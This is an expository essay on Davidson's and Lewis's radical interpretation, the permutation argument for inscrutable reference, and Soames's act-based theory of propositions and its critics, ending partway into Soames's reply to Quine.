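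True T-sentences aren't enough for a theory of meaning. Snow is white and grass is green, so "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Tarski excluded such T-sentences by requiring the right-hand side to translate the left, but Davidson can't require this, because translation is what he wants to explain. He relies instead on the rest of the language, since the interpreter will also hear "Schnee" in sentences that speakers hold true around snow and reject in summer meadows, and a theory that makes it a word for grass will get those sentences wrong.

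### Wilt and his shadow

The same kind of evidence rules out a theory on which "Wilt" refers to some other person while "is tall" keeps its usual interpretation. But it can't rule out reassignments made with a proxy function, the device that Quine came to prefer. In Davidson's example, from "The Inscrutability of Reference" (1979), the function maps each object to its shadow.

Suppose every object has exactly one shadow and no two objects share one. On the ordinary theory, "Wilt" refers to Wilt and "is tall" is true of tall things. On the rival theory, "Wilt" refers to Wilt's shadow and "is tall" is true of the shadows of tall things. The rival theory's T-sentence is that "Wilt is tall" is true if and only if Wilt's shadow is the shadow of a tall thing, which holds exactly when Wilt is tall.

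To prove the general result, write *r*(*N*) for what a name *N* refers to on the ordinary theory and *E*(*P*) for the set of things a predicate *P* is true of. Let *f* be the function that takes each object to its shadow. The rival theory has

*r*′(*N*) = *f*(*r*(*N*)), and *E*′(*P*) = the set of all *f*(*x*) for *x* in *E*(*P*).

Suppose "*N* is *P*" is true on the ordinary theory. Then *r*(*N*) is in *E*(*P*), so *f*(*r*(*N*)) is in *E*′(*P*) by definition, and the sentence is true on the rival theory. Now suppose it is true on the rival theory. Then *f*(*r*(*N*)) is in *E*′(*P*), so there is some *x* in *E*(*P*) with *f*(*x*) = *f*(*r*(*N*)). Since no two objects share a shadow, *x* is *r*(*N*), and the sentence is true on the ordinary theory.

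Predicates for relations work the same way. "Loves" is true of two shadows when the first one's owner loves the second one's. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on whether its parts are true, so the result also holds for compound sentences. "Is identical to" needs no reinterpretation, because two shadows are the same exactly when their owners are.

The proof assumes that no two objects share a shadow. If Wilt is tall, Mo is short and they share a shadow, that shadow is the shadow of a tall thing, so "Mo is tall" becomes true on the rival theory. Sentences with "everything" need a further condition. "Everything is physical" stays true only if every object that "everything" ranges over is the shadow of a physical thing, and Wilt is nobody's shadow. A theorist can restrict "everything" to shadows, or can use a function that shuffles the objects among themselves. Such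 a function is a permutation, which gives the argument its usual name. It might swap Wilt and the Titanic and map every other object to itself.

So far the proof covers only which sentences are actually true. Nimtz points out that an adequate theory must also give the conditions under which a sentence is true, because speakers accept "It's raining" on some occasions and not on others. We can extend the proof by giving each object a stand-in in every possible situation and applying the same reasoning to each situation separately. The stand-in then has to exist whenever the object does. If a function takes Asa to her friend Beth, there are possible situations that contain Asa but not Beth, and there the two theories disagree about which sentences are true. Williams mentions this problem but doesn't think it is serious, since a theorist can pair Asa with a number instead, or with the set whose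 only member is Asa.

If the principle of charity only requires interpreting speakers so that they are right as often as possible, it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary theory to the shadow theory, because speakers are right exactly as often under both.

A stricter requirement would rule out the shadow theory, but Williams argues that it only moves the indeterminacy to an earlier stage. Under this requirement, an acceptable theory must yield the familiar T-sentence by steps that simply follow the grammar of the sentence. The ordinary theory produces "Wilt is tall" is true if and only if Wilt is tall. The shadow theory produces a longer statement about shadows, and turning that into the familiar one takes extra reasoning. However, speakers hold "Wilt is tall" true when Wilt is tall, and equally when his shadow is the shadow of a tall thing. The interpreter observes both regularities, so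 she needs some reason to aim at a T-sentence that matches the first. She might say that only the first is a law of nature, but that would take an argument about laws, which the evidence about speakers doesn't supply.

The argument from rival theories to indeterminate reference also needs the premise that only results for whole sentences constrain reference. *The Price of Inscrutability* distinguishes this controversial philosophical thesis from the technical claim that many assignments of reference give the right results for whole sentences. The technical claim can be proved or disproved.

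Davidson accepted that thesis because he doubted that anyone could explain reference before truth. Many philosophers hope to explain first what makes a name refer to a thing, perhaps by some causal connection, and then to build up the truth conditions of sentences. Davidson admitted that this would work if anyone could carry out the first step. But a causal account, though easy to give for "Wilt", is hard to give for "seven" or "unless". He concluded that evidence bears on a truth theory only through its T-sentences, and that reference is a theoretical notion used only to help derive them.

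In *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, Jackman thinks that this underrates what a truth theory is for. The interpreter also uses it to say what people believe, want and see, and then to explain what they do. Jackman imagines a second Earth, far away, that matches ours atom for atom and always will. One could interpret everything people say here as being about the corresponding objects there without changing the truth value of any sentence. Now suppose a man walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat and remarks on it. On the permuted theory, his remark is about a cat on the other planet. To explain why he made it, the interpreter must say that he has suddenly formed a belief about that cat, and to explain the belief, that he can somehow see it. The interpreter can explain how he sees the cat in the room, but not how he could see the distant one.

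Davidson argued against people who hoped that causation would fix reference. He said that a defender of permutation can reinterpret "sees" and "causes" along with everything else, so that the man stands in a permuted seeing relation to the distant cat. Jackman answers that causation is already part of interpretation, because interpreters make sense of people by taking them to talk about what causes their perceptions. The permuted relation plays no comparable role.

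This is a good objection to Davidson in particular. He ties meaning to the best interpretation, so it should matter to him that nobody would accept the permuted one. A philosopher who thinks reference is independent of interpretation could dismiss that preference as a fact about us, but would have no reason to infer indeterminacy from a tie in the evidence anyway. The objection assumes that explaining people well counts for more than predicting them, since an interpreter would expect the same sounds and movements under either theory.

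### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson accepted that reference is indeterminate and thought this did no harm. Water at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but it has only one temperature. The numbers depend on the scale, and the facts about temperature are what the scales have in common. Similarly, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an interpreter can use a theory on which "Rome" refers to Rome or to an area a hundred miles south of it, as long as she adjusts the predicates to match and doesn't switch theories halfway.

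How much the comparison supports depends on what the two scales share. Three objects at 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are at 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The second gap is twice the first on both scales, so that ratio is a fact about the objects. The third reading is twice the second only in Celsius, so it doesn't follow that the third object is twice as hot as the second. An exact rule converts Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32), and physics describes the quantity both scales measure, which for a simple gas depends on the average energy of its moving molecules.

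The permutation argument meets this standard fairly well. The function *f* is an exact conversion rule that preserves the truth conditions of sentences, the logical relations among them, and whether two names refer to the same thing. But the comparison treats reference like the number on the scale, and whether it should is the point in dispute. Nobody thinks the number 20 is a property of the water, whereas most people think "Wilt" names a man and not a shadow. Someone who thinks reference is part of what a truth theory measures will say that the two theories give different readings of the same quantity, and that at least one of them is wrong.

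The speaker who calls emeralds "blue" is a worse case for Davidson. He thought that either interpretation of her was acceptable, but one makes what she says about emeralds true and the other makes it false, so the truth conditions of her sentences vary as well. The interpretations can be roughly converted into each other, because a change in meaning compensates for a change in belief. But the conversion mainly preserves the fact that she holds "That emerald is blue" true when she looks at an emerald, which is the evidence the interpreter started from. If two thermometer scales had only the height of the mercury in common, they would give us little reason to believe in temperature. In practice, further evidence often helps, such as what she says about the sky, and it is unclear how much indeterminacy of this kind remains in a whole language.

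Davidson concluded that there are facts about meaning, and that many theories can describe them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to have treated indeterminacy as merely a problem about knowledge. That can't be quite right for reference. In a passage Jackman quotes, Davidson also held that if an interpreter can't decide something about the reference of a person's words on empirical grounds, it isn't an empirical feature of those words. Williams accordingly reads him as denying that there is any fact about which reference scheme is correct. The two readings fit together if the facts about meaning are those that stay the same across all acceptable theories, and facts about reference aren't among them.

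The theories still seem to contradict each other, since "Wilt" refers to a man according to one and to a shadow according to the other. Davidson answered that each theory is about a different language. We already treat reference as relative to a language, since "gift" means poison in German and a present in English. On this proposal, "English" picks out a cluster of languages that sound alike but differ in what their words refer to. Williams asks what could make "Wilt" refer to the man in one of these languages and to the shadow in another, when everything that speakers do is the same in both. He suggests that Davidson would have done better to require only that a truth theory used in interpretation be useful, not that it be true. Two incompatible theories can both be useful, just as two incompatible bedtime stories can be equally good at sending a child to sleep. This removes the contradiction,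 but it leaves Davidson with less to say about what the facts of reference would have been.

### Triangulation

In later work Davidson gave causes a larger role. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause people to hold a sentence true, the sentence probably means something like "There's the moon". But any response has many causes. When a child says "table", the causes include the table, the light reflected from it, the pattern on the child's retina, and the carpenter who made the table. Causation alone doesn't show which of these the word is about.

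Davidson's answer involves a second person. The child responds to tables, and a teacher who also responds to tables notices that the child's responses resemble one another. If we trace the causes of both people's responses backward, the two lines meet at the table, not at the retina, because each person has their own retinas. Davidson called this triangulation. Nimtz describes it as a social process of mutual reaction that starts before either creature has language or thought, and he takes it to show that for Davidson meaning and belief both ultimately rest on plain behavioural reactions. On this reading, the interpreter starts from the attitude of holding true, but that attitude depends on something more basic.

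Triangulation narrows the options a good deal. It excludes inner stimulations and gives the interpreter a reason to connect observation sentences with ordinary public situations. But the lines from teacher and child meet at the table's surface, and at the table as it is this morning, just as much as at the table. Teacher and child also respond to a whole situation, so a theory can reinterpret the words within a sentence without changing their reactions; "Wilt is tall", for example, has the same causes whichever theory of its parts one prefers.

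Nimtz thinks that someone who gives causes this role has already conceded more than that. His objection to Quine's proxy functions, that speakers tie some utterances to one segment of a scene, applies here too. Davidson replies that one can also permute causal relations, but that reply looks weaker here because he had already relied on ordinary, unpermuted causation to pick out the table.

### Lewis: starting from all the physical facts

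In 1974 David Lewis published his own "Radical Interpretation", in which evidence is no longer the limiting factor. Lewis supposes that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what affects him and what goes on in his brain. He asks what those facts determine about Karl's beliefs and desires, as we would express them and as Karl would, and about the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis uses the interpreter only to dramatise the question of whether the physical facts settle the rest, and isn't asking how anyone could find out. Chalmers has proposed an analogous project for AI systems, which starts from the computational facts about them.

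Lewis also works in a different order. Davidson's interpreter solves for belief and meaning together, using charity and requiring that truth conditions come from a finite and fairly simple set of axioms and that Karl's beliefs come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours. Lewis thinks this puts too much weight on language. He begins with Karl's behaviour as a whole and looks for beliefs and desires that would make it reasonable, and that a person with Karl's history ought to have. Karl's beliefs should normally show up in what he is disposed to do and say. Lewis turns to Karl's sentences only after this, assuming that Karl generally asserts what he thinks is very probably true.

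This helps with the speaker who calls emeralds "blue", because her beliefs have to explain her actions as well as her remarks. If she picks out an emerald when she wants a stone to match her green coat, she probably doesn't believe that emeralds are blue. Lewis was willing to leave milder cases unsettled. He distrusted any method that was supposed to settle objectively whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of their time-slices. But he did not believe that two radically different systems of belief and desire could both satisfy all his constraints perfectly, and he added that if somebody produced such a pair, it would show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. That makes determinacy very hard to refute, because any surviving rival becomes a reason to look for another constraint, when it might equally be a sign that there was no fact to find.

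He did later look for another principle, after Hilary Putnam pressed a version of the permutation argument. The obvious candidate is simplicity, since the axioms about Wilt are shorter than those about his shadow. Lewis had once relied on simplicity, but warned that reference would then be no more objective than our standards of simplicity. Williams shows how easily those standards shift. If we coin the name "Shilt" for Wilt's shadow and the predicate "shtall" for being the shadow of a tall thing, we can state the shadow theory exactly as briefly as its rival, with the axioms that "Wilt" refers to Shilt and that "*N* is tall" is true if and only if what *N* refers to is shtall.

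Lewis responded by judging simplicity in a privileged vocabulary, whose basic predicates stand for the most fundamental properties in nature. Tallness has a shorter definition in this vocabulary than shtallness does. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism, because it makes some properties easier to refer to than others, whatever speakers do. It restores a fact about reference, but it requires a large claim about nature that Davidson's interpreter couldn't verify by observing speakers.

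### Soames and Ludwig on what truth contributes

Scott Soames objects to an idea that all these arguments depend on, that a theory of truth can serve as a theory of meaning. If we replace "true" throughout the four axioms about Wilt with a meaningless predicate, "T", and stipulate that "T" obeys the resulting axioms, the derivations still go through, because they used nothing about truth beyond what the axioms contain. They now end in "'Wilt is tall' is T if and only if Wilt is tall". If the original theory paired each sentence with a translation of it, so does the new one. A reader who knows that the right-hand side translates the sentence quoted on the left can learn what that sentence means from either theory. On Soames's view, the reader therefore learns the meaning from the knowledge about translation, and the information about truth is not needed.

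Kirk Ludwig has defended Davidson on two grounds. One is that a theory of meaning should not only pair sentences but also show how the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement, which axioms about reference and truth do step by step. This is a good reason to prefer such a theory to a bare list of translations, but the theory with "T" in it has the same axioms in the same arrangement, so it has the same advantage.

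Ludwig's other ground is the role of evidence. An interpreter checks her theory against which sentences speakers hold true in which circumstances. Because this evidence concerns what speakers hold true, she can't tell whether her axioms for an unknown language are right until she reads "T" as "true". This explains why a radical interpreter needs the concept of truth. Soames can accept that, because his objection concerns what someone can learn from the finished theory, and there Ludwig partly agrees with him. In work with Ernest Lepore, Ludwig distinguishes the truth theory from the theory of meaning, which consists in knowing that the truth theory's axioms interpret the words they mention. A person who knew only that "Wilt is tall" is true if and only if Wilt is tall wouldn't yet know that the sentence represents Wilt as being tall.

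## Soames: a structure represents nothing until someone predicates with it

Soames argues that representation begins with people and animals who think of things, or perceive them, as being some way. On the traditional view, the sentence "Wilt is tall" represents Wilt as tall because it expresses a proposition that represents him as tall, and the proposition does so independently of anyone's thoughts or perceptions. Soames asks how any proposition could do that. His argument starts from a puzzle about lists that Bertrand Russell raised in 1903.

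### Russell's list

The proposition that A differs from B seems to have three parts: A, the relation of difference, and B. Russell noticed that if we write down these parts, we have only a list, which is neither true nor false. Adding the relations that connect difference to A and to B makes the list longer but doesn't turn it into a proposition. Philosophers call this the problem of the unity of the proposition.

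Russell suggested that difference really relates A and B in the proposition that A differs from B, while in a list of A, difference and B it is just one more item. But difference relates A and B only if A differs from B. A false proposition would then have nothing to hold it together, so there couldn't be any false propositions.

Soames thinks the so-called problem of "unity" is really the problem of how a proposition represents anything. Any complex thing has some relation among its parts that makes them parts of one thing. Even the set of A, B and difference has one, and nobody finds that set especially puzzling. But the proposition that A and B are different, unlike the set, can be true or false, because it represents A and B as different.

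Russell tried to explain this with a notion of assertion, but assertion is too narrow. Someone who asks "Is Socrates human?" asserts nothing, and someone who says "If Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal" doesn't assert that Socrates is human. Both speakers still use "is human" to represent Socrates as human, one to ask whether he is and the other to say what follows if he is. Soames calls this common element predication. Russell needed predication to occur inside propositions whether or not there were any people. The phrase "humanity is predicated of Socrates" seems to describe this only because it leaves out who does the predicating, and on Russell's view nobody does.

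Gottlob Frege looked for the answer in the parts themselves, holding that the part corresponding to a predicate is incomplete and has a gap for another part to fill. Soames finds this more metaphor than explanation. He also thinks the theory refutes itself when Frege extends it to what predicates refer to. Frege has to say that no name or description can pick out what a predicate refers to, but to say so he must pick it out. This led him to the odd conclusion that the concept *horse* is not a concept.

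### Identity is different from difference

Soames uses the sentence "Identity is different from difference" to test whether the arrangement of a proposition's parts can explain how it represents, if the parts themselves can't. The parts here are two relations, identity and difference. Difference occurs twice because a speaker predicates it of identity and of difference itself.

Identity and difference are both relations between two things, and a speaker can predicate either one or predicate something of it. So one can't guess their roles here from the kinds of things they are. One could do that with "Socrates is human", because nobody can predicate a man of anything. If anything in the proposition shows which role each part has, it must be the arrangement.

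Write *i* for identity and *d* for difference. At least four ordered pairs are candidates for the proposition:

- ⟨*d*, ⟨*i*, *d*⟩⟩
- ⟨⟨*i*, *d*⟩, *d*⟩
- ⟨*d*, ⟨*d*, *i*⟩⟩
- ⟨⟨*d*, *i*⟩, *d*⟩

Mathematicians often define the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}, which turns the first candidate into {{*d*}, {*d*, {{*i*}, {*i*, *d*}}}}. There are also tree diagrams like those linguists use for sentences, such as these two:

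```
    •              •
   / \            / \
  d   •          •   d
     / \        / \
    i   d      i   d
```

Soames thinks it is absurd to ask which of these is the proposition. He objects that none of them is good enough. If they all were, we could pick one and admit that the choice was arbitrary. A set has members, a pair has an order, and a tree has branches, but nothing in their nature indicates that anyone predicates one part of the others. Different rules for reading the first pair yield different claims.

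| Rule for reading ⟨*d*, ⟨*i*, *d*⟩⟩ | Resulting claim | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate the outer item of the two inner ones | Identity is different from difference | Yes |
| Do the same, then deny the result | Identity is not different from difference | No |
| Predicate the middle item of the other two | Difference is identical to difference | Yes |

The philosopher Jeffrey King makes a similar point about grammar with an invented language, Nenglish. Its words and grammar look just like those of English, but a sentence with a name followed by a predicate is true if the thing named *lacks* the property. For example, "Amelia talks" is true in Nenglish when Amelia doesn't talk.

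We could adopt the first rule, and the pair would then represent identity as being different from difference, but only in the way a sentence does, because people had given it a meaning. On the view Soames is criticising, a proposition *is* the meaning of a sentence, not something that has a meaning itself. Someone who explains the English sentence by the pair, and the pair by a reading rule, has only translated the sentence into another notation and still has to say what that notation means.

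The rival view, that a proposition is a set of possible worlds, faces the same difficulty. We could use the set containing worlds 1, 2 and 3 to claim that the actual world is one of the three, or to claim that it isn't. Replacing the set with the corresponding function from worlds to truth values doesn't help. Soames points out that the function would represent nothing if its values were the North Pole and the South Pole instead. He thinks the original function seems to represent something only because we already understand truth, which we learned about by thinking about propositions.

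### Propositions as types of event

In *What is Meaning?* (2010), Soames proposed two remedies. The more modest one keeps the formal structures as models. A theorist can use the pair of Socrates and humanity to keep track of what people do when they think of Socrates as human, and their predications give the pair its interpretation. It hardly matters which pair or tree she picks, because it is only a model. But people also think about propositions, as when someone hears a claim and thinks "That's not true". Soames argues in *Yes, The Search for Explanation is All We Have*, a reply to critics from a 2016 conference session, that a theory that offers only models can't explain such thoughts, because ordinary people have never come across the models.

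Soames's more ambitious remedy, developed in *Propositions as Cognitive Event Types*, identifies propositions with types of mental event. Whenever someone sees or thinks of an object *o* as red, she predicates redness of *o*, and her doing so is an event at a particular time and place. The proposition that *o* is red is the type to which all such events, actual and possible, belong. In each of them someone represents *o* as red, and the events have nothing else in common as representations. So the proposition represents *o* as red and nothing more, and it is true if and only if *o* is red. To entertain a proposition is to do the predicating.

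Propositions still depend on agents, but as users rather than interpreters. An ordered pair represents something only if agents assign it a meaning, whereas agents only have to produce instances of an event type. No one needs to interpret the type, because representing *o* as red is part of what makes an event an instance of it.

Predicating needn't be deliberate. Soames mentions the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. The lines stay the same, but the viewer predicates first one property of them and then another, usually without choosing to. An animal with no language can predicate too, and neither the viewer nor the animal needs the concept of a proposition. Creatures that can also notice similarities among their own thoughts can group those thoughts into types, and so come to think about propositions.

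More complicated propositions are sequences of mental operations. To entertain the proposition that 6 cubed is greater than 14 squared, a person applies the cubing function to 6 and the squaring function to 14, and predicates *being greater than* of the results, 216 and 196. On this account, two propositions can be true in exactly the same possible worlds and still be different, because they involve different operations. Someone who thinks that Cicero shaved Cicero predicates shaving of Cicero and Cicero. Someone who thinks that Cicero shaved himself first forms the property of shaving oneself, then predicates it of Cicero.

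Frege and Russell could easily allow for propositions that nobody has ever thought of, because their propositions didn't depend on thinkers. Soames needs a further principle to allow for them. He holds that if people have predicated a property of some things and thought of some object, then the type of event in which someone predicates that property of that object exists, even if no such event ever occurs. He adds that a proposition can be true without existing, just as Socrates can be admired without existing.

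Soames's theory is meant to cover a world without thinkers, where grass is still green. Soames read one of the objections in Speaks's *Representational entities and representational acts* as a charge that the theory's treatment of this case is circular. The alleged circle is that the proposition would represent grass as green in that world because anyone there who judged that grass is green would be predicating greenness of it, and they would be predicating greenness of it because of what the proposition represents. Soames replies in *Clarifying and Improving the Cognitive Theory to Meet its Explanatory Burden* that neither fact explains the other. Predicating greenness of grass is the same thing as representing it as green, and this explains both what the proposition represents and what would happen if someone entertained it.

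### From events to acts

Soames originally said that event types inherit their content from their instances. King objected that events don't generally share the features of the people in them. When King hugs Annie, for example, the event doesn't hug her. So it isn't clear why an event in which someone represents *o* as red should itself represent *o* as red.

The objection led Soames to change his explanation in *New Thinking about Propositions* (2014), a book he wrote with King and Jeff Speaks. He now starts with agents, who represent things in the basic sense. Acts represent only in an extended sense, much as we call an act stupid because someone who does it is behaving stupidly. We need the extended sense because we want to assess people's thoughts one at a time. Someone may be right about the mug and wrong about the table, and to say so we need separate items to call true and false.

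Soames also came to prefer identifying propositions with acts instead of with types of event. He had ruled this out in 2010 because it sounds absurd to say that what a mathematician proved is something somebody just did. But the event-type view sounds no better, since it implies that what she proved is something that happened. Soames withdrew the argument because a good theory may tell us surprising things about what we have been talking about all along. In his reply to critics, he says that to entertain a proposition is to perform it. It is then trivial that someone who performs the act of representing *o* as red represents *o* as red, just as it is trivial that someone who performs the act of jumping jumps.

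Ben Caplan asked for a principle specifying which features of agents we can transfer to their acts in this derivative way. Soames welcomed the search for one but didn't think his theory needed it. He offered to stipulate that "the proposition represents *o* as red" means only that agents who perform it represent *o* as red. He could then explain truth directly, by saying that the proposition is true if and only if anyone who performed it with the aim of representing *o* accurately would succeed.

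The stipulation answers Caplan, but it weakens the original claim, since saying that a proposition represents something is now just shorthand for saying what agents do when they perform it. Ordered pairs are still excluded, because agents can't perform a pair.

King also found a version of the arbitrariness problem in Soames's theory. A person can think that Romeo loves Juliet in at least three ways. She can predicate loving of the two of them in that order, form the property of loving Juliet and predicate it of Romeo, or form the property of being someone Romeo loves and predicate it of Juliet. These are three different acts, but there seems to be only one proposition. Soames suggests two solutions and doesn't choose between them. We could accept three propositions and define belief so that anyone who believes one believes them all, or we could count the act of doing any one of the three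 as the proposition. This problem is smaller than the one about pairs and trees, because each of these acts represents Romeo as loving Juliet, whereas a pair represents nothing without a rule. But it shows that acts and propositions aren't divided up in the same way.

### Looking for predication

Speaks wonders whether the events Soames describes exist. When he attends to his own mind, he notices seeing something as red, judging that it is red and asserting that it is red, but he doesn't notice a further event of predicating redness that accompanies each of them. Soames leaves predication undefined, and Speaks thinks this is harder to accept for something we never seem to encounter.

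Soames replies that seeing *o* as red is one way of predicating redness of it, and imagining *o* as red is another, so there is no further event of predicating to notice. Similarly, someone who punches a bag with her right hand doesn't also perform a separate punch that uses no hand. Judging that *o* is red involves more, since the person also adopts this way of thinking of *o* as a basis for further thought or action, but even then predicating needn't be a separate episode that comes first.

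Speaks then asks why we shouldn't do without predication and treat seeing, judging and asserting as representational in themselves. Soames answers that affirming, denying and doubting that *o* is red have something in common. If one person affirms that *o* is red and another denies it, we can ask whether what they disagree about is true. That question is about how *o* would have to be, not about either person's attitude. Soames needs predication to pick out this common part. His argument is a good reason to believe there is a common part, but it explains little about what predicating is.

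### Can a structure have truth conditions by its own nature?

In his argument about pairs and trees, Soames assumes that a structure gets its truth conditions from us. The opposing view, which we can call structural internalism, is that a structured proposition has its truth conditions by its own nature, before anyone interprets it. Schiffer (2015) gives two defences of it in *Cognitive Propositions*.

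Schiffer accepts that ordered pairs have no truth conditions without interpretation, but denies that propositions are ordered pairs. The pair of Ava and Bob, together with the relation of loving, is only a model of the proposition that Ava loves Bob, and a model can lack features of the thing it models. He takes the proposition itself to be a basic kind of abstract thing whose truth conditions are essential to it. He thinks we need to explain how it can have truth conditions only if we also need to explain how sets can have members.

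Soames thinks propositions need more explaining than sets do. He also rejects Schiffer's suggestion that the truth conditions of propositions are as unproblematic as the conditions for having a property. Being white is a way for a thing to be, and it is clear what it takes for something to be that way. But it isn't obvious what a proposition would have to be in order to be true or false. If propositions are basic abstract things, we also want to know what it is to entertain one, and why someone who does so thereby represents Ava as loving Bob. On the act theory the answer is trivial. Schiffer could say that entertaining is basic too, and then both theories would have an unexplained relation between people and something abstract. But everyone already agrees that people represent things, whereas only someone who believes in Schiffer's propositions needs this special relation to them.

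Schiffer's other defence keeps the pairs. Take the pair of Socrates and the property of being Greek. Either Socrates has that property or he doesn't, whatever anyone thinks. Schiffer calls his having it the pair's T-condition and his lacking it the pair's F-condition. These conditions give the pairs relations to one another that are just like the logical relations among propositions. We use propositions to describe mental states because the logical relations among propositions mirror the causal relations among the states, and the pairs seem able to serve the same purpose without anyone interpreting them.

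But each pair comes with both conditions, and nothing in the pair makes Socrates' being Greek the condition for truth rather than for falsity. Suppose someone regularly moves from a state we label with the pair of Socrates and *being a Greek philosopher* to one we label with the pair of Socrates and *being Greek*. If we read both pairs by their T-conditions, she reasons well. If we read them by their F-conditions, she mistakenly infers that Socrates isn't Greek from his not being a Greek philosopher, when he might have been a Greek potter. This gives us a reason to prefer the T-conditions, but that reason comes from how she moves between states, not from the pairs. So Schiffer's argument shows that pairs are good labels for beliefs and that a person's reasoning may help settle how to read the labels, but it doesn't show that the pairs settle this on their own.

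### King's facts and Speaks's properties

King agrees with Soames, in *Critique of Two Views*, that propositions represent because of what agents do, but he thinks that propositions are facts about language. Simplified a little, the proposition that Michael swims is the fact that, in some language, one expression stands for Michael, another for swimming, and the two are in a grammatical relation that speakers use to ascribe the second to the first. Speakers spontaneously take "Michael swims" to be true if and only if Michael swims, and this gives both the sentence and the fact their interpretation. The view has a clear advantage over choosing freely among pairs and trees, because the grammar of actual languages provides the structure.

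Soames has two main objections to King's account. The first is that it requires speakers to have "cognitive access" to the facts about their sentences before they can interpret the proposition. If this access consists in knowing or believing something, it is already an attitude to a proposition, and the explanation is circular. If it is something else, King hasn't said what. The second objection is that anyone who understands "Michael swims" already uses the sentence to represent Michael as a swimmer, so she has entertained the proposition before she interprets King's fact.

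Soames's other objection is that creatures without language must also be able to believe propositions, because learning a language requires beliefs about what other people are doing and talking about. In 2007 King credited our prelinguistic ancestors with "proto-beliefs" rather than beliefs. He later allowed that perceptual experiences have their own contents, which prelinguistic creatures could believe. Soames welcomes this but worries that perceptual and linguistic contents might then never be the same, even though a person can see that a mug is red and then say exactly what she saw.

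Speaks departs further from Soames. He identifies the proposition that Amelia talks with the property of being such that Amelia talks. If Amelia talks, everything has this property, even a rock, and the proposition is true; otherwise nothing has it. In *Representation and structure in the theory of propositions*, Speaks (2012) says that propositions have truth conditions but aren't about anything. He compares believing a proposition to stealing an object. Stealing a car may be worse than stealing bubble gum, though the car itself is neither right nor wrong. Similarly, what someone believes affects what she represents, but the proposition needn't represent anything itself.

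Soames objects that Speaks's view loses the connection between truth and accuracy. A portrait is accurate when its subject is as the portrait represents it, and a proposition seems to be true for the same sort of reason. Speaks can keep the connection for portraits, maps and sentences, since on his view they represent by having a proposition as their content. He denies only that propositions themselves represent, and few common-sense beliefs bear on that.

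Speaks faces a harder problem in telling his properties apart. The property of being such that Amelia talks and the property of being such that Amelia talks *and arithmetic is incomplete* belong to the same things in every possible situation, because arithmetic is necessarily incomplete. Yet someone can believe the first proposition without believing the second. Soames distinguishes the properties by what a person represents when she predicates them, and asks how Speaks can distinguish them without relying on representation.

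Speaks argues against both King and Soames that if propositions represent essentially, explaining how agents bring a proposition into existence doesn't explain why it represents. When he folds a white paper airplane, he brings into existence the proposition that this airplane is white, at least if such propositions can't exist before the things they are about. But his folding doesn't explain why the proposition represents the airplane as white. The later version of Soames's theory can answer that the proposition is itself the act of representing the airplane as white, so agents don't first create it and then give it content. This explains why the proposition has its content in the same way that we might explain why every jump involves leaving the ground. But it explains this only as well as we understand what it is to predicate whiteness of something.

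### Redness or a permuted property

In Davidson's shadow example, something is "shred" if it is the shadow of a red thing. Predicating redness of a mug is correct in exactly the same circumstances as predicating shredness of the mug's shadow. Soames would count these as different propositions, because one act represents the mug and the other represents its shadow. But we still need to explain what makes someone who looks at the mug predicate redness of it rather than shredness of its shadow. We can't answer that she has redness in mind and not shredness, because that is what we wanted to explain.

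Soames takes it for granted that a person can represent something as white, for example by seeing, visualising or imagining it as white, or by using the words "is white". He expects us to learn more about predication by studying perception, imagination and language, and thinks a naturalistic explanation should work this way.

Soames does say that a person can directly predicate a property of an object that she perceives, remembers perceiving or has a name for. If this makes the mug the target, the shadow interpretation fails, because it has to change the object along with the property, and the mug isn't the shadow of anything. The argument then depends on what makes the mug the thing she perceives. As we saw, Davidson replies to such appeals that one can permute the perceiving relation too.

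Even with the mug fixed, there are rival properties that belong to the same things, such as being red and being red while arithmetic is incomplete. Soames can say that a small child can't predicate the second because she has never thought about arithmetic. But this assumes that she can predicate the first. On that point, he says only that we are perceptually aware of ways things can be as well as of things, and that perception "somehow" makes properties available to predicate. He also holds that someone who sees a mug as a particular shade of red predicates redness of it too, so a single perception can involve more than one property.

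Schiffer complains that Soames doesn't explain what it is to be acquainted with a property, though predicating a property requires being acquainted with it. Soames replies at length to the related complaint that his propositions are as abstract as the ones he rejects. He says he never objected to abstract things themselves, only to the lack of an explanation of how we know about them. On acquaintance with properties, he says only that we have it, often through perception. His rivals King and Speaks do no better here, since, as Speaks points out, all three assume that people have access to properties. In a footnote about a frog that sees a fly, Speaks suggests that causal relations probably fix what the frog's brain state represents, and that the frog doesn't need to interpret anything.

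A defender of indeterminacy could therefore use Soames's argument about pairs against him, because more than one assignment of properties may fit everything a person does, just as more than one rule fits a pair. But while a pair has only its members and their order, a person has senses, a history and ways of reasoning. Any of these might determine whether the person predicates redness or shredness, although the theory of propositions as acts doesn't tell us which does.

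## Soames's case against Quine: meaning fixed without being deducible

Soames argues that Quine gave no good reason to think that nothing makes a person predicate redness rather than shredness, though Soames doesn't say what does. He thinks Quine's most powerful argument confuses whether the physical facts determine what a word means with whether anyone could work out the meaning from those facts. Soames argues this in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference* (1999) and in the second volume of his history *Philosophical Analysis in the Twentieth Century* (2003), which Byrne reviews in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*.

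### All the truths of nature

In *The Place of Quine in Analytic Philosophy*, Soames (2012) states the indeterminacy thesis in terms of *N*, the set of all truths of nature, known and unknown. According to the thesis, any theory of translation has incompatible rivals that accord equally well with *N*, and there is no objective sense in which one of them is true and the others are not. This would still hold if we knew everything about the speakers' brains, surroundings and the history of their language.

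Soames takes a theory of translation to consist of claims that one expression means the same as another. He suspects that Quine wants the rival theories to contradict each other logically. But "'Gavagai' means the same as 'rabbit'" and "'Gavagai' means the same as 'undetached rabbit part'" contradict each other only if we add that the two English expressions differ in meaning.

### The behaviourist argument

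Soames finds two routes to the indeterminacy thesis in Quine. The more familiar one relies on behaviourism:

1. If the truths of nature determine translation, then the truths about behaviour determine it.
2. The truths about behaviour don't determine translation.
3. So the truths of nature don't determine translation.

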